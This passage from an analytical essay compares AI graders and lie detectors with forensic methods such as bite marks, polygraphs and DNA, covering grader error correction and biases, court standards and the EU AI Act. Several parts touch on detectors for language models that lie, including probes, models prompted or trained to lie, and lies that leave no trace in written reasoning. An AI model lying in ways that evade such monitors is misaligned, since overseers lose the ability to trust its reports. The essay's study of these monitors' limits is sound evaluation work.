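Developers also use graders in training, where the verdict becomes a reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two such rewards. One is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, plus a bonus for detail and relevance, because otherwise a model could score well by saying very little. The other depends only on whether any part of the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a reward that gives more weight to claims that are central to the answer.

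A grader's mistakes could do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training can steer a model towards whatever wrong answers the grader passes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) looked for this problem in a project that needed tens of millions of checks. The grader's agreement with human annotators rose from 89% before training to 95% afterwards, and in 200 samples it passed no answer that the annotators rejected. This is reassuring, but only the wrong answers among the 200 could have revealed the problem, so the true rate of wrong passes could still be a few percent.

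### How well graders agree with people

Researchers usually validate a grader by having people grade some of the same claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used two graduate students, and Jung and colleagues used two doctors. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used two annotators to check three graders of claims made by AI search tools.

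| Source | Humans with each other | Grader with first human | Grader with second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | 73.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| Jung and colleagues | 69.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 87.8% | 80.4–90.2% | 90.1–95.0% |

The graders agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but that doesn't establish how accurate the graders are. The two students disagreed on 27% of claims, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.5%, by the same reasoning that applied to bite-mark examiners. A grader that agrees with such labels 77% of the time could be better or worse than the students.

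Overall agreement also hides that passes are often more reliable than fails. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had two people audit 300 automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. The legal grader in *Beyond Case Law* had the same weakness. A developer who counts every fail as a falsehood will make the graded model look worse than it is.

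Wilde and colleagues found this tendency in their own grader and partly defended it. Senior reviewers examined over 200 claims that the grader had failed and the experts had passed, and concluded that 60% of these fails were correct or involved real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

The experts had missed some errors. But NewsBench's rules require raters to mark ambiguous claims as true, so under those rules the grader was wrong to fail them. A review limited to claims on which the grader and the experts disagreed can also only improve the grader's record, because it excludes false claims that both passed.

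### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows how often a grader accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones can correct the overall score it gives without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, applies it to language models used as graders.

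Let $s$ be the grader's sensitivity (here, the share of correct answers that it passes), $c$ its specificity, $\theta$ the true share of correct answers and $p$ the share of all answers that the grader passes. Its passes consist of correct answers that it rightly passes and incorrect ones that it wrongly passes:

$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta) = (s+c-1)\,\theta + (1-c)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

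$$\theta = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 500 of 1,000 answers are correct. It passes 450 correct answers and 150 incorrect ones, so the observed rate is 60%. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

With these error rates, the raw score is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. The shrinkage factor, $s+c-1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, in which case the formula divides by zero.

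Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a set of answers that both people and the grader have marked. If the grader passes 90 of the 100 answers that people marked correct, and fails 70 of the 100 that they marked incorrect, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.7. Another 200 answers would probably give slightly different estimates, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies the difference. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 41% to 59%, however many more answers the grader alone marked.

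If people instead marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the model and ignored the grader, the interval would be narrower, at about 43% to 57%. Lee and colleagues worked out that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than human marking with the same number of labels. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though a grader on another benchmark was.

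### When the correction makes things worse

Labels are much more useful if developers can reuse them for the next model. But developers who do this assume that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. In the following invented example, the grader is less reliable on model A's answers, and the developer has calibrated it only on model B's.

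| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 70% | 65% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share the grader passes | 64% | 69% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 57% | 65% |

Model A is really 5 points better, but its raw score is 5 points lower. The correction divides this mistaken gap by 0.6, which widens it to about 8 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, reports a real case. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting the scores with a shared calibration set widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The grader's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's, and dividing 12.7 by 0.38 gives about 33.

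Calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, PPI++, starts from the human marks for each model and uses the grader only to refine them, so a poor grader does less damage. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models, but a reassuring result isn't enough. On maths questions, the data were compatible with no difference in J, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 or 9 points, depending on the grader, between two practically equal models.

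The correction can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each recommended title with eight similar catalogue entries and decided whether any was the same item. Ravikumar tested the grader against 201 human labels and used the results to correct its scores. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the corrected rate of invented titles was below zero for three of the four models.

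Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled titles that were not in the MovieLens catalogue. Three labels certainly leave the specificity almost unknown. The grader got all three right, but it could still be missing up to 63% of invented titles. However, a poorly measured specificity can't by itself make the corrected rate negative. By the formula above, the corrected share of invented titles is

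$$1-\theta = \frac{s-p}{s+c-1}$$

As long as J is positive, the corrected rate is negative only when the grader passes a larger share of titles than its estimated sensitivity. The published error rates imply that the grader's only mistake on MovieLens was failing one of 40 real titles, so its estimated sensitivity was 97.5%. It passed more than 97.5% of the titles from three of the models. If it had passed the title it failed, none of the corrected rates would have been negative. When nearly every title is real, developers need to know the sensitivity to within a fraction of a percentage point, and 40 labels are far too few to estimate it that precisely.

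The same check exposes a problem with NewsBench. Its published averages imply that the grader passed only about 73% of the true claims in its test set, yet it passed more than 95% of all claims in the benchmark. The two figures can't both describe the same grader on the same kind of claim. Wilde and colleagues deliberately raised the share of unsupported claims in the test set, but that alone wouldn't change the pass rate for true claims. Either the test claims were harder than ordinary ones or the way they were selected distorted the estimate, so the test results can't be used to correct the benchmark scores.

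### Position, length and a model's own work

A grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades because it responds to things other than accuracy. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes three known biases in graders that choose between two answers. They may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer or because a related model wrote it. A developer can detect position bias by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changes.

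Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer may be better. The CallM method takes groups of comparisons, such as those in which one answer is longer, checks whether the grader's confidence matches how often people preferred that answer, and adjusts the confidence to fit. This reduced the measured biases on five datasets and made the graders more accurate at predicting people's choices. But if people prefer long answers even when they contain mistakes, the adjusted grader will also rate those answers higher.

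Some of the variation in verdicts is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a grader repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different graders agreed 76% of the time. Running one grader several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the random variation, but not the systematic differences between graders.

Evidence on whether graders favour their own answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded medical answers ranked its own answer higher than the other graders ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when graders had to apply a rubric, and the bias grew with answer length on health and coding tasks. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for answers from a grader's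 own model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when graders did not know who had produced the work.

The type of work being graded may explain part of the conflict. Chae and colleagues had graders score selections instead of written text, so the graders had no familiar wording to favour. They also found that scores rose when they labelled a selection as the grader's own and fell when they labelled it as another model's, regardless of who had made it. Favouring similar text and reacting to labels therefore seem to be separate effects, and hiding names removes only the reaction to labels.

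A grader that can't answer a hard question correctly may pass any plausible wrong answer, including its own, without any self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a grader chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the related problem that answers from models in a grader's own family may get higher marks because they are better.

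A wrong answer marked correct inflates the score, whether the grader favours the model that wrote it or lacks the knowledge to catch the error. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding the models' names doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that shared errors won't go away as models improve.

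Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders, treating their answers as the answer key. A wrong answer counts as correct if the grader makes the same mistake. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own.

This matters for NewsBench, where GPT-5.5 came first for factual accuracy according to a grader built partly on GPT-5.5. Its lead may be real, especially since the grader could search the web. But the published figures for the grader's accuracy combine claims from several models, so readers can't tell from them whether the grader was more lenient towards GPT-5.5.

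Adding graders from other companies helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Two witnesses to a car crash are better evidence than one because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but the second account adds very little if both people only heard about the crash from the same neighbour.

Suppose two graders each pass 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and half of the answers are correct. An answer that one grader passes has an 82% chance of being correct. If the graders make errors independently, an answer that both pass has a 95% chance. But if the second grader passes 60% of the incorrect answers that the first one passed, the chance is only 87%.

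Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine graders from seven model families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

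All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the pairs were ambiguous, but disagreement among people explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

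Language models also tend to make the same errors when grading plain factual claims. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number in true statements and asked three small models whether the results were true. Even among statements that a stronger model could recognise as false, all three models passed 15.9%, about three times as many as they would if their errors were independent. Sending a claim to a person only when the graders disagree would miss all of these. A panel of three larger models also unanimously passed 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

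When Zhou and Lin gave the three small models a trusted reference text, no statement with altered numbers was accepted by all three. With even a poor search tool, a majority accepted only about 2% of false scientific claims, down from 21%, but also only about 30% of true ones, down from 60%. Giving graders better evidence therefore seems more promising than adding more graders.

### When the answer key is doubtful

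The correction formula assumes that people agree on the right answer or have a procedure for settling it. NewsBench's fact-checkers had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts can reasonably differ over whether the evidence supports "most".

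Wilde and colleagues had a senior expert settle such cases. This produced a usable answer key, but a stricter expert would have produced a different one, which would have changed the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity.

Other researchers pool several people's labels into one. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested graders on descriptions of computer code, found that pooling often makes graders appear to match or surpass humans when the human raters disagree. Pooling averages out individual quirks, so a grader may agree with the pooled label more often than two people agree with each other. A fairer test compares how well the grader and a single person each agree with the pooled label.

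The system under test can also influence the labels. Ravikumar discarded an early set of labels because the matching software under test had chosen which catalogue entries the labeller saw, so nobody could notice the matches it had missed. The later labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which may have swayed the labeller, much as background information can sway fingerprint examiners.

On some subjects, models may know more than the people who write the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult maths problems written by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Until then, a grader could have marked a correct solution wrong because it did not match a faulty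 key. The review may also have missed some errors, since an AI that makes the same mistake as a problem's author is unlikely to flag it.

### Claims that a computer can check

For some claims, a computer can supply the ground truth. If a model claims that its program sorts lists correctly, anyone can run the program on test lists. A single failure disproves the claim, although passing every test doesn't rule out an error on some other list.

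Mathematical proofs can be checked more completely. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. The systems had to write their solutions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and no expert or language model had to decide whether its proofs were valid.

Somebody still has to translate each problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof of it doesn't solve the original problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, a Google project had already translated 50 of the problems. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18 and warns that errors may remain. But checking a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof, and people can check the statement before any model attempts the problem.

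Researchers could test graders at little expense on mathematical proofs that Lean can check. A grader could mark thousands of proofs without access to Lean, and the researchers could then compare its verdicts with Lean's. They would have plenty of invalid proofs and no disagreement between labellers. But the resulting error rates would not show how often the same grader is wrong about other subjects, such as a missile treaty or the effects of a drug.

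## How courts and regulators decide what to accept

The developer of a grader can decide how much testing is enough, but a judge must apply a legal standard when deciding whether a jury may hear an expert. The first such standard in the United States came from a case about a lie detector.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a deception test based on his blood pressure. The trial judge excluded the evidence. In 1923 an appeals court upheld that decision in *Frye v. United States*, holding that a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

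The result of this test depends heavily on who counts as the field. In Frye's case the court looked to physiologists and psychologists, who had no stake in the method. If it had asked only people who gave deception tests, it might have found general acceptance. For bite marks, the obvious field was forensic dentistry, whose members already believed in the comparison.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the federal rules of evidence had replaced the Frye test. Federal judges now had to assess reliability themselves. The court suggested five things to consider:

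- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether researchers have published it and had it peer reviewed
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

None of the five Daubert factors is compulsory, and the Supreme Court set no maximum error rate. A judge can therefore admit a method with no measured error rate if the other factors seem favourable. Many states have adopted some version of Daubert, but others, including California, New York and Illinois, still use a general acceptance test.

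Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets the federal test for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and show that the expert applied them reliably to the case. PCAST matched its two kinds of validity to the last two requirements.

Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury. A judge who did this could admit a doubtful method and leave the defence lawyer to point out its faults. The "more likely than not" standard applies to the judge's finding that the method is reliable, so a method doesn't qualify just by being right 51% of the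 time.

### Why bite marks got in and polygraphs stayed out

In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court upheld the use of evidence from an unusually deep bite on a murder victim's nose, although the dentists who testified acknowledged there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. The court reasoned that jurors could look at the models and photographs and judge the match for themselves. Later courts cited *Marx* and similar decisions as grounds for admitting much poorer marks.

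Following earlier decisions makes the law predictable, but it is a bad way to decide whether a method works. If 20 courts admit bite-mark analysis because an earlier court did, they add nothing to the evidence that court had. The National Research Council concluded in 2009 that the courts had been "utterly ineffective" at dealing with unvalidated forensic methods.

A fingerprint case shows how hard it was for a judge to depart from this pattern, even after *Daubert*. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that examiners could describe similarities between prints but could not declare a match, because nobody had adequately tested how often they were right. He reversed the ruling two months later, after hearing more about the FBI's training and proficiency tests. He wrote that excluding fingerprint matches until researchers had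 done better studies would make the best the enemy of the good. The first large study, published nine years later, found a low rate of false matches, so his second ruling turned out reasonably well, but the same argument would also have admitted bite-mark evidence.

For decades, courts cited Frye as precedent for excluding polygraph evidence. Most still exclude it, although New Mexico generally admits it and some other states allow it if both sides agree in advance. The jury heard about Emmanuel Mervilus's failed test because of such an agreement.

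In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman accused of using drugs wanted to show that he had passed a polygraph. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule that bans all polygraph evidence, noting that scientists disagreed about whether it was reliable. Four justices added that judging credibility is the jury's job. That objection would remain even if polygraphs were more accurate, and it would apply equally to an AI judge that scored a witness's testimony.

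Measured accuracy can't explain why courts treated the polygraph more harshly than bite-mark comparison. By 2003, dozens of usable studies had shown that the polygraph performed well above chance, while bite-mark comparison had a handful of small studies with poor results. Most of the courts' good reasons for distrusting the polygraph applied at least as strongly to bite marks. Who offered the evidence probably also mattered. Prosecutors usually offered pattern evidence, often against defendants who could not afford an expert of their own, whereas Frye and Scheffer were both defendants trying to prove their honesty.

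### How scientists repaired DNA evidence

American courts could easily have kept accepting DNA evidence without adequate validation, as they did with bite marks. They had already admitted it in dozens of cases by 1989, when lawyers for José Castro challenged it in New York. Police had found blood on Castro's watch, and Lifecodes, a commercial laboratory, reported that the blood matched that of a woman who had been stabbed to death.

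Lifecodes' method at that time produced bands on a film, each positioned according to the length of a piece of DNA. The laboratory had a numerical limit for how far apart two bands could be and still count as a match, but it had declared matches outside that limit. It had also dismissed two extra bands as contamination without proving it. The judge accepted that DNA could in principle identify people, but excluded the claimed match because the laboratory had not carried out the method properly. The jury could still have heard that the blood was not Castro's own.

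These problems took several years to fix. The National Research Council published reports on forensic DNA in 1992 and 1996, and a 1994 law led to national quality standards and regular proficiency tests. Laboratories stopped comparing bands and began counting how many times short stretches of DNA repeat, so examiners now compare whole numbers instead of judging positions on a film. Researchers also measured how common each variant is in different populations, so experts could give a defensible probability of a chance match. In 1994 Eric Lander, a geneticist who had criticised the evidence in Castro's case, and Bruce Budowle of the FBI, later a co-author of the hair study, wrote that the dispute was over.

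PCAST accepted DNA analysis as foundationally valid for samples from one person and simple mixtures from two. Other forensic methods are now often compared with these uses of DNA analysis, but not every use of DNA is as well established. When a mixture comes from several people, it can be unclear which variants belong to whom, so laboratories use software to calculate how strongly the evidence suggests that a suspect contributed. In a 2016 New York murder case against Oral Nicholas Hillary, one program linked Hillary to the sample and another gave an inconclusive result. The judge excluded the first program's result because the laboratory had not validated the program under its own conditions.

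Courts have excluded the polygraph for a century, and it has not improved as DNA testing did, so exclusion alone does not explain why DNA testing improved. One difference is that DNA analysis came from molecular biology. Scientists who understood it worked in universities and had no need to defend forensic laboratories, so both sides in Castro's case could find independent experts. Bite-mark comparison had few experts outside forensic dentistry.

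Scientists could also fix the problem with DNA evidence. The variants were real and measurable, but the field lacked clear rules and data on how common each variant was. No rule for reading a polygraph chart can separate a frightened innocent person from a guilty one if their bodies react in the same way. Finally, prosecutors wanted DNA evidence badly enough to support the work of fixing it. Police and agencies that valued the polygraph could keep using it outside court, so exclusion affected them less. Courts seldom excluded bite-mark or hair evidence, so those fields rarely faced that pressure to improve.

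### The proposed rule for machine evidence

Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system. In the New York case *Matter of Weber*, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember the prompt or explain how the tool worked. When the court tried Copilot, it got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

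The law is less clear when no expert testifies. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer could similarly run a suspect's interview through an AI lie detector and testify about the score.

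The judiciary's committee on evidence rules, which Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025), the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it for comment. The draft would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

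The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) summarised 59 public comments on the draft rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics feared that "machine-generated" would cover emails, dashcam videos and hospital monitors. The committee's reporter answered that the rule applied only to output equivalent to an expert's opinion, which a dashcam video is not. This reading is fair, but so many lawyers misread the text that its wording was clearly a problem.

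Other critics thought the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, whom the other side can cross-examine. The rule's supporters replied that parties can already do without them, and that the rule would add a hurdle. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to require an expert in every case, noting that the documents offered in place of one often come from the company selling the tool.

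The Justice Department argued that there were only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and that courts could manage with the existing rules. The ACLU disagreed, saying that prosecutors often present the output of investigative tools through officers who don't know how the tools work. Neither side gave figures for how often this happens. The department also warned that a single ruling on a tool could affect many later cases, which would give parties a reason to litigate strategically. That concern is reasonable, but the history of bite-mark evidence suggests that an early ruling made without a proper hearing can affect later cases just as much.

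Commentators also disagree about whether a court should admit a system that nobody can explain. The law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito think a judge must be able to trace how the system reached its conclusion. They describe an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was responding to a copyright tag that appeared only on horse pictures. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, who discuss AI lie detection among other uses, think independent testing could be enough. They borrow a question from two AI researchers about whether to trust an untried aircraft that comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or one that has completed 100 flights safely.

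A test on pictures without the tag would have exposed the horse classifier's reliance on it, so the example doesn't settle the argument. But testers have to know to remove the tag, and they can learn this from an explanation of how the system works. Feigenson and Carney themselves found no tests of generative AI that would satisfy Daubert.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side and, normally, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, which according to Furman could include "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone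 independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side can access it. Few AI lie detectors on sale would do well on these points.

The committee chose to consult technology experts before deciding whether to publish the new version. Rule 707 was not on the U.S. Courts list when other proposed evidence rules went out for comment in August 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group of lawyers that had opposed the first draft, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Any revived version would be more than three years away at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

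Bellin instead proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and the same limit, with its exceptions, would apply to what an AI told them. Furman's committee doubted that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

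### Lie detectors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their intended use, before anyone offers their output in court. It bans some uses and classes others as high-risk, which requires developers and users to meet a list of duties. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Use | Treatment | Applies from |
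|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Polygraphs and similar tools in policing | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Polygraphs and similar tools in migration, asylum and border control | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Emotion recognition in other settings | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The Act therefore does not ban a system like iBorderCtrl, but national law or data protection law may still forbid a tool that the Act classes as high-risk. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply with the Act.

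The workplace ban may not cover every lie detector. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but the ban mentions only emotions. A system that looks for fear and treats it as a sign of lying would seem to fall under the ban. A system that reads only the transcript of a job interview would not, because written words are not biometric data. It would probably still be high-risk as a recruitment tool. In the United States, the 1988 law on private employers' use of polygraphs may cover more systems, because its definition of a lie detector includes any "similar device" used to give an opinion on someone's honesty.

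Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must use suitable data, allow for human oversight, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that accuracy in the instructions. A published error rate would be an improvement on most commercial lie detectors. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and developers of polygraph-like tools for police and border agencies can assess their own compliance. They register these tools in a non-public part of the EU's database. The developers of iBorderCtrl could have met the duty to state an accuracy figure with their own test on 32 people, although regulators might have found the data inadequate.

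The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes. A European version of the Pentagon's AI polygraph, used only to look for spies, would probably be exempt.

### AI judges inside companies

Neither the rules of evidence nor the EU's AI Act sets a standard for an AI judge that a company uses to grade or monitor its own models. The rules of evidence apply only if someone offers the AI judge's output in court. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers decisions about people, such as whom to hire or admit to a country. It does not include grading a model's answers or checking its reasoning for lies.

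The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. A regulator could argue that this rules out an unvalidated grader, but the Act does not require developers to measure or report a grader's sensitivity or specificity.

An internal judge also has no opposing side looking for its errors. Castro's lawyers had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the laboratory's work, and a long pretrial hearing to present what they found. When a grader accepts a false claim or a probe classifies a dishonest answer as honest, the people harmed may never learn that the system was involved. Unless the company invites outsiders to test the system, only its own staff are in a position to find the error.

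## What the forensic and AI cases share and where they differ

Forensic methods also differ in who tested them. An outside laboratory ran the best firearms study, while forensic dentists mostly tested themselves. The table compares the seven cases on this point and four others.

| Method | Signal | Source of ground truth | Who measured the errors | How test items compare with real use | Claim made from the result |
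|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | Tooth marks in skin | Bites made in pigskin with known teeth | Forensic dentists, in a few small studies | Dead, still skin instead of a struggling victim | The suspect is "the biter"; later, "not excluded" |
| Hair | Features seen under a microscope | Mitochondrial DNA | A team that included an FBI scientist | Real cases, but not a random sample | The hair is the defendant's, sometimes with unsupported odds |
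| Polygraph | Breathing, pulse, blood pressure, sweating | Assigned roles in mock crimes; confessions | Many research groups | Single incidents, mostly with low stakes | The person is deceptive, or cleared |
| Fingerprints and firearms | Ridge patterns; marks left by guns | Prints and cartridge cases of known origin | The FBI; the Ames Laboratory | Similar items, but volunteers knew it was a test | A certain match; later, a very low error rate |
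| AI judging people | Face, voice, eyes or words | Assigned lies; trial verdicts | Mostly developers; academics for general-purpose models | Mostly volunteers with little to lose | "Scientifically proven" detection |
| AI judging language models | Activations, follow-up answers, written reasoning | Instructions to lie; beliefs found in written reasoning | The detectors' developers, then other researchers | Prompted or trained lies, not the kind developers fear most | High accuracy on test sets |
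| AI grading claims | The claim, often with evidence | Human labels, answer keys, computer-checked proofs | Mostly the people who use the grader | Often real answers, sometimes chosen to be hard | Rankings of models by accuracy |

Researchers can be surest of the correct answers when they make the test items themselves, but those items may not resemble real ones. This is mostly not a problem for fingerprint comparison, because a volunteer's thumb leaves the same kind of print as a burglar's. But volunteers who lie in mock crimes and models prompted to lie may not behave like the liars a detector is meant to catch.

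The analogy with forensic science therefore depends on the type of AI judge. Lie detectors, whether for people or for models, are most like the polygraph, because the right answer depends on what the speaker believes. Graders are closer to fingerprint comparison, because people can often check independently whether a claim is true. The polygraph's record is a reason for pessimism about lie detectors, but much less so about graders. Fingerprint examiners worked for a century before anyone tested them on a large scale, and they proved fairly accurate. Some graders could also prove fairly accurate once they are tested that way.

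### Failures that recur

Polygraph researchers who relied on confessions could study only the cases that a confession had settled. Lie detectors for language models have the same problem, because Cooney and colleagues had to discard any trained lie that the model's written reasoning did not reveal. Some detectors for people have it too. *Enhancing Lie Detection Accuracy* (2024) used 121 videos of real-life truth and deception, and in trial footage of this kind the labels depend on what a court could establish. Tests of graders on formal mathematical proofs can avoid the problem, because a computer supplies the answers. Otherwise, some selection is unavoidable, and it does the most harm when the missing items are also the hardest, which seems likely for lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning.

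Developers testing their own products is mainly a problem with AI that judges people, such as iBorderCtrl and most commercial systems. Lie detectors for language models have had more outside scrutiny. Cooney's team found the mistake in Apollo's threshold, although it also tested a probe of its own. Scrutiny of AI graders varies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 medical studies reported no test for bias and 13 involved no human evaluators. Self-testing can still be useful. FBI scientists helped run the 2011 fingerprint study, and PCAST could recalculate its error rate because the researchers had published their counts.

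Error rates measured on one population often don't hold for another. This problem arises with AI graders when a developer corrects one model's score using error rates measured on another model. A fixed grader can also lose agreement with people because users have started to bring it different cases, as *PromptOps* (2026) describes. The Intercept found that Converus, which sells lie detectors for people, was marketing its tools for a wide range of situations despite its own adviser's doubts about the data. Lie detectors for language models also did much worse on new kinds of lies, but the researchers tested for the drop and published it.

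Overstated conclusions are easiest to find in the marketing of detectors for people, but they also appear in work on AI graders. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a correlation of 0.34 between a grader's scores and human scores on 60 answers as "practically meaningful agreement". That correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scores, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.55. The grader's scores were also within 0.75 points of the human scores on average on a ten-point scale, but that is easy to achieve if most answers get similar scores. Cooney and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

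### Why AI judges are easier to test

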